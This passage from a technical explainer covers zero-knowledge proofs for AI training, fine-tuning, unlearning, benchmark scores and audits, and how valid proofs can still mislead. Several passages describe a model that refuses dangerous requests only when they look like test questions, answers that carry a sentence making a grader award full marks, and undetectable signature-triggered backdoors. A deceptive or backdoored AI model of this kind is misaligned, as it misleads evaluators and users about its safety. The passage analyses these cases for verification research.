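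A bigger concern is that the developer controls the machine that runs the checking program. Liu and Sharma hide the program's keys in deliberately scrambled code and assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract or alter its code. Cryptographers have broken similar schemes before. A zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but it would be slower.

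The witness can also show whether a particular passage was in the declared data, because it contains a hash of every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens. A reworded passage wouldn't match. These hashes may reveal the data. Neighbouring runs differ only by the token that drops out and the token that comes in, and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows only ten billion such pairs. If the hashes are public in the form Liu and Sharma describe, someone could probably reconstruct the text, which would be a problem for a private dataset though not for open data.

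### Proving the steps in zero knowledge

Zero-knowledge proofs don't need such a program, and they keep the data hidden. Garg, Goel and colleagues defined proofs of training in 2023 and built one for *logistic regression*, a simple method that weighs a list of features to make a yes-or-no prediction. For a 4-gigabyte dataset of 262,144 records, the prover took close to an hour on the work that depended only on the data and less than ten minutes on the rest.

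Some models make training easier to check because the finished model contains enough evidence to do so. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) uses this property for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree consists of questions such as "is this person's income above 30,000?", and at each point the training algorithm selects the question that most improves the predictions.

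The ZKBoost prover checks the finished trees instead of building them again. It runs every record through them, calculates how much each possible question would have improved the predictions, and proves that the chosen question was the best one. It can check the trees in parallel, whereas training has to build them one at a time.

For 100 trees, ZKBoost's proof took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast local network, depending on the dataset, and 32 to 93 minutes on a slower connection. The two sides exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes. ZKBoost uses whole-number arithmetic, which changed the models' accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The proof is interactive, so a bank that wanted to convince all its customers would need a different method.

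Melissaris and colleagues also found that some earlier proof designs were vulnerable to values that wrap around the modulus. A cheating prover could use this to reverse the result of a comparison, for example to present a poor question as the best. Their system adds range checks to prevent this.

The same shortcut isn't available for neural networks, because nobody knows how to tell from the finished weights alone whether a particular sequence of steps produced them. The prover has to work through the steps instead. A system called zkDL can prove an update to a network with 10 million weights in less than a second, according to figures that Liu and Sharma quote.

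Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos presented in 2024, uses recursion to combine the proofs for all the steps into one. Each proof after the first shows that its step is correct and that the prover has checked a valid proof for the previous step. The verifier needs only the last proof, whose size doesn't grow with the length of the run. For VGG-11, an image model with about 10 million weights, Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step. The zkDL and Kaizen teams used different hardware and networks, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from recursion.

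At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take about 2.9 years. The developer already knows the weights at every step, so it could instead prove many steps at the same time and then combine the proofs in pairs. A thousand machines might finish in just over a day, but they would do at least as much computation in total. VGG-11 is also tiny by current standards. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step for a model with 400 billion weights would take more than a year.

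A proof of training can also establish a property of the finished model that tests can't confirm. Confidential-DPproof, from 2024, proves *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the model. Training achieves this by limiting each example's gradient and adding random noise. A developer who chose the noise alone could pick values that barely hide the data, so the auditor has to help generate the random numbers. Training and proving an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, took about 100 hours.

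### Fine-tuning under a data policy

Fine-tuning takes fewer steps than training a model from scratch and can change far fewer weights. With *LoRA*, a common method, the developer freezes the original model and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million weights, while the two thin matrices might have 65,536 between them. The prover still has to run the whole model forwards and backwards, but it only has to prove updates to the thin matrices.

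Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA was the first system to prove such steps. It took about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also has the developer prove that it followed rules about the training data. The developer hashes each example together with its source, licence and category, and puts the hashes in a Merkle tree. Before training, it publishes the tree's root, a hash of the public starting model and a list of limits, such as at most 600 medical examples per pass through the data. Each step's proof shows that the examples came from the tree, without revealing which ones, and a running count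 shows that the developer kept to the limits.

This lets a customer check that the developer followed its written data policy, to the extent that the labels are accurate. If the developer has labelled a pirated book as licensed, the proof will treat it as licensed. A trusted outsider would need to check the labels before the developer commits to them.

Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than a fifth of a second to check. These figures would be impressive for a large model, but the description of the experiments doesn't name the model used. The training figures also seem inconsistent, because a pass of 10,000 steps with 64 examples each would use 640,000 examples, nearly twice as many as all the training datasets contain. Until someone repeats the experiments, VeriLoRA's slower figure is a safer guide.

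### A proposal for the largest runs

Proofs about much larger training runs would be useful to regulators. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but relies on those developers to report the total. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that a developer could prove such claims while slowing its training by less than 10%.

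Their design checks only a sample of the training steps. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers for every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. An auditor then picks some steps to check. The developer reruns those steps on ordinary GPUs and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the numbers match the published hashes and that randomly chosen calculations are correct. The proof would follow the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, so the developer wouldn't have to convert the model to whole numbers.

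Those hashes alone wouldn't show that the training took place, because the developer could publish consistent records for a run that never happened. The auditor would therefore attach devices to the network to record the traffic between the machines, and that traffic would have to match the computation in the proofs.

The estimate of the overhead mixes tests with projections:

| Part of the work | Reported from tests | Projected for Llama 3.1 405B |
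|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate numbers | 1.6–3.3% with existing code | 0.5–1.5% with better code |
| Storing the weights for the last 100 steps | None | 81 terabytes, less than 0.1% of the cost |
| Total | None for the whole system | About 2–10% |
| Making the proofs | None | Not part of the total |

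At the hashing speed from the tests, the total would be about 3% to 12%. The projection also assumes a simple way of dividing the model among GPUs, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with a more complicated one that splits individual matrices between GPUs in the same machine. Existing methods for making this repeatable reduce the speed of communication between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to solve this problem.

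They describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would take some 500,000 times as much work as training. This comparison overstates the savings, because their figure covers only the extra work during training and leaves out the proofs. Checking a sample of steps should still take far less work than proving them all, though it can miss rare cheating.

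The proposal doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or runs spread over several data centres, and most leading models involve at least one of these. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. They think the alternative, special chips for checking training, would take six to ten years.

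### Proving that a model has forgotten

A developer may have to remove someone's data after training, for example because European privacy law gives people a right to erasure. *Unlearning* means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues built proofs for this, but the prover then has to do all the work of proving a training run. Balan and colleagues point out that the verifier often has to know which data the developer removed, so the proof may not need to keep that data secret.

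*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids retraining. A company sends a model to phones, which then train their copies on their owners' private data. If the company has to withdraw some of its original training data, every phone must update its copy, but the company isn't allowed to inspect the result. The company sends each phone a list of the weights most closely connected with the withdrawn data. The phone sets those weights to zero and adjusts the others by a fixed formula to preserve what the model learned from its owner. The phone then proves that it followed these instructions.

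Making the proof for an image model took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes. The image model regained about 99% of its accuracy on the owner's data. A small language model regained only about 70% of its original accuracy.

The proof shows that the phone carried out the instructions correctly, but not that the instructions made the model forget. Maheri and colleagues assess the forgetting by experiment. A phone could also keep its old copy of the model and go on using it.

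Complete retraining doesn't prove which data the developer used either, because different data can lead to the same weights. In the earlier example, an input of 3 with a right answer of 9 gave a gradient of −18. An input of 1 with a right answer of 11 also gives 2 × (2 − 11) × 1 = −18, so the weight again becomes 2.18.

Maheri and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this on a larger scale. The developer retrains only on data it is allowed to keep, but picks batches whose gradients imitate those of the deleted data. Every step is correct and the proof is valid, yet the model still contains information that was supposed to be removed, because the choice of batches lets it in.

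Some researchers have concluded that unlearning can only be defined as a procedure, since no one can tell from the weights alone whether it took place. The procedure then has to leave the developer as little choice as possible. For example, the developer can't pick convenient batches if a random seed outside its control determines the order of the data. ZK-APEX avoids this problem because its update involves no random choices.

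Likewise, a proof about the original training shows that the declared data and procedure lead to the committed weights. It doesn't show that the developer never trained on anything else, only that any other training wasn't needed to reach those weights.

### Before the first step

Even a perfect proof of training covers only what happened after the starting weights, $W_0$. A developer could train a model on pirated books, declare the resulting weights as $W_0$, and then correctly prove that all later training used licensed text. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights. Their verifier can examine them, but inspecting billions of numbers is unlikely to reveal that the model was trained on the books.

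If training starts from random weights, the developer can generate them from a public seed so that anyone can reproduce them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include a check of the starting weights in their first proof. A public seed doesn't work for fine-tuning, which starts from a model already trained on other data. A hash can confirm that the starting point was a particular release of Llama, but it doesn't show what Meta trained that release on.

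The proof also doesn't establish whether the training data is safe or where it came from. Poisoned examples pass every check if the developer included them in the committed dataset. So do answers copied from another company's model, even if that model learned them from texts the developer promised not to use.

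## Can test results of a secret model be proved?

Customers often care more about how well a model works than about how it was trained. Developers usually report scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions with known answers, but outsiders can't repeat a test on weights they don't have. Because a score is a count of correct answers, developers can support it by proving that the model produced each answer.

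### From proved answers to a proved score

In the scheme that South and colleagues built, the developer publishes a hash of its weights, runs the model on every question in a public test and makes a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same hash, so the developer can't use one model for the easy questions and another for the hard ones. For $N$ questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the score is

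$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[f_W(x_i) = y_i\bigr],$$

where $f_W$ is the model with weights $W$, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The developer can publish all the answers and proofs. Anyone can then count the correct answers, or look for something the developer didn't report. For example, a face-recognition model with a high overall score might be much more accurate on white and male faces. But a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation of the model. To prevent this, the developer can make one more proof, which shows that all the separate proofs are valid and that the score follows from them. The developer then publishes only the score and this final proof. This takes extra computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score.

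A user of the service can later challenge the provider to prove one of its answers with the same hash. The challenge is meant to expose a kind of fraud that South and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A company trains a safe version of its model that performs slightly worse, reports that version's safety results and then serves the better-performing version. The served model has different weights, so the company can't produce a valid proof unless the safe version happens to give the same answer. South and colleagues suggest that users could pay for challenges and receive a reward whenever the provider fails one.

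In 2024 the scheme was practical only for tiny models. A proof for a simple classifier of handwritten digits took 0.3 seconds, but a language model with 250,000 weights needed 2,781 seconds per token and a 219-gigabyte file of proving data. At that speed, a test of 10,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken 322 days.

### A budget for 10,000 questions

By November 2026 the same test was practical for a model more than a million times larger. If each of the 10,000 questions is multiple-choice and fills a 1,024-token prompt, the test contains 10.24 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100, the proofs would take about 26 hours. An ordinary server running the test without proofs would need roughly 20 minutes of GPU time.

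Committing to the weights also takes the developer 39 minutes. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, so 10,000 separate proofs come to about 188 gigabytes. Checking them one after another on 24 processor threads would take about 47 hours. But Help Net Security reports that one thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so 24 threads working on different proofs could finish in about two and a half hours if the computer had enough memory.

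*Maverick* (2026), whose system is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, quotes a slower figure for FlashProve, 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. At that speed, the test would take nearly seven days. The difference is mostly due to batching, which suits a benchmark because all the questions are available at the start and nobody is waiting for a reply.

Sampling would further reduce the computing time and total size of the proofs. The developer could publish all 10,000 answers first and then prove 500 of them, picked at random by someone else. If the developer had falsified 100 answers, enough to change the score by one percentage point, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The 500 proofs would take about 1.3 GPU-hours and 9.4 gigabytes.

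Multiple-choice tests suit FlashProve because its default proof covers a single token, which is enough to answer A, B, C or D. Longer answers are harder to prove. The score also comes from the integer version of the model, so a developer that serves the floating-point version would need separate evidence that the two versions score about the same.

### Who picks the test

A developer that proves its own scores can still choose which ones to publish. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a certain kind of question, and the developer runs it on 20 tests, each with 100 such questions. By luck alone, the best of the 20 scores will typically be about 79%. The developer can prove that score and never mention the other 19. The developer could also have trained the model on the test questions, and South and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would pass every check.

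Both tricks become much harder if an auditor picks the questions after the developer has committed to the weights. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, describes an audit of this kind for language models:

1. The auditor announces what it will measure and which results count as a pass. The developer turns the model's architecture and the chosen measure into a circuit.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
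3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and commits to the result and to the numbers that pass between layers.
5. Working back from the last layer to the first, the developer uses sumcheck to reduce a claim about each layer's output to one claim about its input and another about its weights.
6. The auditor checks that the claims connect from layer to layer, that the weights match the commitment from step 2 and that the input matches the texts from step 3. It also recomputes the lookup tables, because a developer that supplied the table for an activation function could choose the function.
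7. The auditor accepts if every check succeeds and the result is within the announced range.

The usual measure is the model's *loss*, which is low if the model predicts a text well. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its total loss would be 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. Loss can measure whether specialised training worked. *zkLLMPoT* cites research in which further training on biomedical text reduced the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. The same training increased the loss on the kind of text the model was originally trained on, so the auditor's choice of texts can determine whether the model appears to have improved.

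*zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using a 512-token text and an A100 GPU. These times include only the covered operators and are sums of separate timings of the main operations on made-up numbers. Some of those timings were interpolated from other sizes, and the paper gives no timing for a complete proof. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. If the 13-billion-weight figure holds in practice, an audit with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours.

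*zkLLMPoT* certifies a test result, not a training run, although its name is short for a "proof of training" for language models. The proof contains no training steps, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how many steps there were. A company that had stolen another company's weights could commit to them and get the same certificate. *zkLLMPoT* compares its speed with that of Kaizen, but Kaizen proves a different claim because it covers the training steps.

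The order of the steps protects a set of test texts for only one audit, because the proof treats the texts as public and a developer could train its next model on them. The auditor would therefore need new texts for every audit. *zkLLMPoT* also assumes that the auditor follows the rules. If the auditor leaked its texts before step 2, this would defeat the purpose of the commitment, and the resulting proof would look the same.

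Some evaluators have good reason to keep their questions secret, for example if they test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of a private test set and using proofs that hide the questions and answers. FlashProve can't hide the questions because anyone checking a proof needs to see the prompt. An evaluator could check the proofs itself and sign the score, but then the public would have to trust the evaluator.

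### Auditing for copyright, censorship and fairness

Testing a model can't answer some questions about it, because they also concern the training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that it trained the committed weights on a committed dataset. An auditor can then request any calculation on the weights and dataset, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

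A photographer, for instance, may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their pictures. The developer uses a program that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its features, and proves that no training image's list is close to the list for the photographer's picture. For a *censorship* audit, the developer proves where a recommendation system ranks an item among a random sample of others. A user can compare that rank with how prominently the site displays the item. In a *counterfactual* audit, the most demanding kind, the developer trains the system twice with different inputs or settings and proves how the recommendations changed.

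| Audit | Size of the test | Estimated cost | Time on one machine at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship, rank to within 5 percentage points | 600 sampled items | $0.42 | 20 minutes |
| Censorship, rank to within 1 percentage point | 14,979 sampled items | $10.59 | 8 hours |
| Copyright | About 1,000 training images | $108 | 3.5 days |
| Counterfactual | Two training runs on 900,188 film ratings | $8,456 | 9 months |

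The sample sizes for the censorship audit come from *Hoeffding's inequality*. If $\hat{q}$ is the rank estimated from $N$ random items, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $q$ is the true rank, then

$$P\bigl(|\hat{q} - q| > \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 600 items and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the right side is 0.10, so the estimate is within 5 percentage points at least 90% of the time. In the tests, the estimate was off by 1.1 points.

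Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. But their recommendation system had only about a million weights. The $108 also appears to leave out the proof of training, which cost at least $282 for an image classifier whose accuracy was within one percentage point of normal. At 10 cents an image, a copyright audit of a billion images would cost $100 million. Proving has become much faster since 2024, but *zkLLMPoT* works on larger models partly because it leaves the training data out of the proof, so it can't be used to answer the photographer's question.

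A copyright audit is also limited by its measure of similarity. An altered copy of a picture may differ enough to pass, and an unrelated picture of the same subject may be similar enough to fail. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input data is genuine and that the developer prepared it correctly.

Several systems prove fairness. According to Balan and colleagues, Confidential-PROFITT proves that a developer trained a committed decision tree fairly. OATH lets users confirm that the answers they receive come from a model trained to be fair with respect to traits such as sex, race or location.

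What such a proof is worth depends on its formula for fairness. The one in *zkLLMPoT* is the difference between the model's losses on texts about two groups,

$$v = L(S_0) - L(S_1),$$

and the auditor accepts if $v$ is close to zero. Suppose the average loss is 1.0 for the first group and 1.3 for the second. The developer could pass by improving the model for the second group. It could also pass by making the model worse for the first group until both losses were 1.3, which would help nobody.

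### Graders and tools outside the proof

Many tests can't be graded with an answer key alone. HumanEval, for example, asks a model to write short programs, and the grader runs each program to see if it works. If the developer publishes the programs with proofs that the committed model wrote them, anyone can run them. South and colleagues say that keeping the programs secret is much harder, because the developer must then also prove that they ran correctly.

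If another model grades the answers, the developer can publish the answers and use a public grader, so that anyone can repeat the grading, though a few close verdicts might change on different hardware. If the grader is secret, the developer must also commit to its weights and instructions before the test, and prove that it gave the reported verdicts. If the grader also processed 1,024 tokens per question and gave a one-token verdict, the total would rise from 26 GPU-hours to 52. The proofs would show only that the grader gave these verdicts, not that the verdicts were correct. If an answer contained a sentence that caused the grader to award full marks, the proof of that score would still be valid.

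Proofs leave more unverified in tests of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Each tool's output becomes part of the model's next prompt. A proof shows what the model wrote in response to that prompt, but not whether the tool produced the output. A developer that wanted its model to seem incapable of breaking into a server could feed the model false error messages.

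The evaluator can close this gap by running the tools on its own computers and sending the results to the model. The evaluator then knows what every prompt contained, and the developer has to prove only the model's replies. The main obstacle is that an agent's record of its work soon exceeds FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens.

Trusted hardware can cover the whole test, although researchers have found ways to forge its reports. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) describes "attestable audits", in which a safety benchmark runs inside a secure enclave and the chip's signed report covers both the model and the test conditions. The paper describes zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of weights as computationally prohibitive. Since FlashProve, that assessment is too pessimistic for short multiple-choice tests, but it still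 seems right for long agent tests.

### True scores that measure the wrong thing

*zkLLMPoT* warns against reading its certificates as a general guarantee of a model's safety. For example, one of its measures is a model's loss on a passage. An unusually low loss can be a sign that the model memorised the passage during training, but a model also predicts a cliché easily without having seen that exact passage. The proof would establish the loss in both cases, and someone would still have to judge whether it indicated memorisation.

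A model may also behave differently during a test. In South and colleagues' version of the Volkswagen story, the company swaps one model for another, and the weight commitment exposes the swap. But the real Volkswagen used software in the same car that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. A single set of weights could likewise refuse dangerous requests worded like test questions and comply with the same requests in ordinary conversation. The safety score would be true and every later answer would match the same commitment, so the commitment wouldn't reveal the difference.

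## How can a valid proof still mislead?

A model that behaves well only during tests can mislead people even if every proof about it is sound. Checking software can also accept a proof of a false claim because of a fault in the protocol (the mathematical procedure that the prover and verifier follow) or in the code that implements it. Sometimes the protocol and the code both work, but readers think the proof covers more than it does.

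### Circuits that can predict the challenges

Most proofs about AI models use the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which a hash function, instead of the verifier, chooses the *challenges*, the random points at which the proof checks the computation. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that this is secure if the hash function behaves like a source of pure randomness. But a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run, and in the early 2000s cryptographers designed protocols that became insecure for this reason. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), these protocols were so contrived that many programmers assumed practical systems were safe.

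In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a practical system, the non-interactive form of GKR, was vulnerable too. GKR is the layer-by-layer protocol behind many proofs about neural networks. For any hash function the system uses, they can design a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false output. The circuit contains the hash function, so it can compute the challenges and adjust its internal values to pass the verifier's checks at those points.

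Such a circuit can also do a normal job. In Quanta Magazine's example, someone hides the malicious part inside a program that grades homework. The program still grades every set of answers correctly, so testing it would not reveal the malicious part. But a student could use it to "prove" that wrong answers had passed.

The attack doesn't work on interactive GKR, because the circuit can't compute a number that the verifier hasn't picked yet. An auditor who can exchange messages with a developer can therefore avoid the attack, but this doesn't help a provider that wants to send each user a finished proof. *zkComposer* (2026) describes GKR with Fiat–Shamir as standard in proof systems for machine learning. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the standard way of building hash-based systems can, in principle, also fail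 with Fiat–Shamir.

Experts disagree about how much this attack matters in practice. An attacker must get the verifier to accept the special circuit, and Thaler told Quanta Magazine that people are unlikely to choose such a circuit because other programs for the same task would probably be more efficient. He worries more about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir code. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the theory exciting but doesn't expect the attack to break real systems. Ran Canetti of Boston University considers the attack "probably" serious, because programmers often adapt code for different machines and an attacker could slip something into code too complex to audit.

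Canetti's concern applies to neural networks, whose circuits can have tens of millions of equations that nobody reads individually. Still, a transformer does not need to compute the proof system's hash function. If a public compiler generates the circuit from a published architecture, anyone can rerun the compiler and check that it produces the same circuit. The risk is greater if the developer supplies the circuit or keeps the architecture secret.

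### Making the challenges harder to predict

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov suggested requiring the hash function to be more complex than the circuit, so that the circuit can't contain it. Polyhedra, the company whose Expander software they had attacked, quickly released a patch based on their suggestion. Arnon and Yogev consider such a general rule highly impractical, because engineers design hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large computations.

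Their alternative keeps the fast hash function but adds a puzzle:

1. The prover hashes its messages so far, which gives it a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle. This has to take more steps than the circuit contains.
3. It hashes the messages again, together with the solution, to get the challenge.

The circuit is too small to solve the puzzle, so it can't compute the challenge. The verifier can check the solution quickly. For a language model, solving the puzzle would have to take more work than running the model's entire circuit, but proving that circuit already takes far more work than running it.

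Arnon and Yogev prove their method secure in an idealised model, and only for protocols with three messages. They explain how it stops the known attack on GKR, but leave a formal analysis of protocols with many rounds for later. Rothblum warns that stopping this attack doesn't rule out another. For every hash function of practical size, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) construct an interactive argument that loses its soundness under Fiat–Shamir, even against an attacker who can run only very shallow circuits. Their examples are theoretical, but they mean that no such hash function is safe for every protocol.

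### Missing constraints

Even with a secure protocol, a valid proof can mislead if its circuit is flawed. A circuit consists of equations, or *constraints*, and the proof shows only that the prover has numbers that satisfy all of them. If the designer forgets a constraint, a dishonest prover may be able to choose some of those numbers freely.

Rounding provides a simple example. To show that 4,625/100 rounds to 46, the prover uses the equation

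$$4{,}625 + 50 = 100 \times 46 + 75$$

and a range check that the remainder, 75, lies between 0 and 99. Without the range check, the prover could claim that the answer was 900 and the remainder −85,325. The equation would still balance, and the wrong number would pass to the next layer of the model.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this bug, because an honest prover supplies the right numbers whether or not the circuit forces it to. Users can't see the bug either, because they receive only the proof.

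*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) studied 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems, mostly built for blockchains. Most were in the circuits, and about 96% of those were missing constraints. The figures cover only reported bugs, so they don't show how often AI proof systems have missing constraints.

Developers also have a reason to remove constraints, since having fewer makes proving faster. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why many are unnecessary. Frameworks build a model's circuit from ready-made pieces, each with all the checks it would need on its own. For example, one piece may check that a number is below 1,000, and the next piece may then check that the same number is below 500.

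Removing either of two checks from a circuit can be safe even when removing both is not. Suppose a circuit requires that $x + y = 10$ and that $x$ and $y$ each lie between 0 and 10. Removing one range check is safe, because the equation and the other range check imply it. Removing both would let a prover use $x = 1{,}000$ and $y = -990$.

Xue and colleagues built a program that records which constraints justify each fact about a circuit. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, and it rejects circular justifications like the one above. They tested it on circuits from two frameworks, ezkl and zkml, with up to 25.3 million constraints. By their own measurements, it removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%. Earlier tools removed at most 0.4%.

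The smaller circuit is guaranteed to accept only numbers that the original circuit would have accepted. If the original is missing a constraint, the smaller one has the same gap.

### Machine-checked proofs and running code

Researchers can also find mistakes by having a computer check the security proof. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and, according to Help Net Security, used Lean to prove that the verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

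The Lean verifier is slow, so most users would run a faster one written in C++, which lacks the Lean verifier's guarantee. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but a soundness bug might appear only with a malicious proof that the tests did not include.

Anthropic acknowledges that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running programs may not match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code, and the team supplies an interactive visualizer to help.

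No part of the prover has been formally verified. This could compromise secrecy but not soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false claims whatever software produced them. If a bug made the prover leave out or reuse the random numbers that hide the weights, its proofs could still pass every check while leaking information to anyone who collected them.

*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) analyzes interactive GKR with truly random challenges. The running system uses Fiat–Shamir, which the paper explicitly excludes, citing the 2025 attack. A customer told only that the protocol had a machine-checked soundness proof could easily assume that the proof covered the running system.

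*Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (2026), a post on Singh's personal blog, reports three bugs in LeanMultisig, a blockchain project that also has a Lean formalisation. The bugs were in its Fiat–Shamir code, which generates the proof's challenges. One let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. A similar bug in an AI service might let a provider use a proof about one prompt as a proof about another.

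*VRMaaS* (2026) guards against this in a prototype for proving the scores of reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. The prototype derives each challenge from a hash that covers the commitment to the weights and the identifiers of the request, the verifier and the service's configuration. Changing any of these changes the challenges, so a proof made for one request won't verify for another.

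AI systems can now help write the formal proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes how the company Succinct used Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to some hash-based proof systems. The theorems rested on thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal considers the formalisation strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for peer review. A person still has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the theorems describe the security that users need.

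It would help if more projects stated what kind of evidence supports each claim. Song does this for FlashProve-Next by labelling claims as Lean theorems, proofs on paper, assumptions, measurements, estimates or open questions. Engineers have begun to translate running code into Lean automatically and prove theorems about the translation, so far mainly for parts of blockchain systems.

### A true statement about a backdoored model

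A valid proof can mislead even when none of these faults is present. Allen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose owner wants it to stop at stop signs. A proof can show that the car's program produced a certain output from certain video. It can't show that the program recognises stop signs, because "stop at stop signs" is the owner's intention and isn't part of the computation.

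Testing can reveal many flaws in a program, but some are designed to escape it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide such a flaw using digital signatures. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to build a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The contractor keeps a private signing key and builds a model that checks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of each application. The model reverses its decision if it finds one, and otherwise behaves exactly like a normal model.

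The bank could test the model on millions of applications without finding a problem. To find an application on which the backdoored and normal models disagree, it would have to forge a signature, which is computationally infeasible. Even someone who had seen applications that triggered the backdoor couldn't create another application that would trigger it.

This result assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. If the bank had the weights, it might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Users of a secret model can't inspect its weights. The provider can sign the weights, commit to them and prove that every answer came from them, and every proof will be valid even though the model has a backdoor.

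For some simpler models, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data, if a certain mathematical problem is hard. In one construction, a contractor training the model follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training would therefore still succeed if the contractor had chosen those numbers. A random seed from outside the contractor's control would block this method, but not a backdoor planted through the training data. The researchers did not prove that this construction works for large language models.

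Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the exact pattern that triggers the backdoor. Adding noise is easier with images or measurements than with text, where changing a single word can change the meaning.

### Reading the statement

By default, a FlashProve proof supports only the statement that an integer version of a model, with weights that match a certain commitment, gives one particular token the highest score after a given text. This is much narrower than "Llama 4 Maverick wrote this reply", which advertising for a verified service might say. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore needs to read its exact statement. The list below includes the questions that Ticong suggests for business customers.

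| Part of the statement | What to find out | How a valid proof could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which commitment does the proof use, and who vouches for it? Is it for the original model or a converted one? | If the provider is the only source of the commitment, it could belong to any model. |
| Inputs | Does the proof cover the whole prompt, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and tool results? Is it tied to this request? | The provider may have proved a correct answer to a shortened or altered prompt. |
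| Decoding rule | Must each token be the model's first choice? If not, which others are allowed, and who controls the randomness? | A lenient rule may accept a reply that another model wrote. |
| Tokens | Which tokens does the proof cover, how many may break the rule, and does it check where the reply ends? | The rest of the reply, and any tokens allowed to break the rule, may come from elsewhere. |
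| Architecture | Who produced the circuit, and can anyone compare it with the advertised model? | A proof about a model with some layers removed is valid for that smaller model. |

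## How do the pieces fit together from data to answer?

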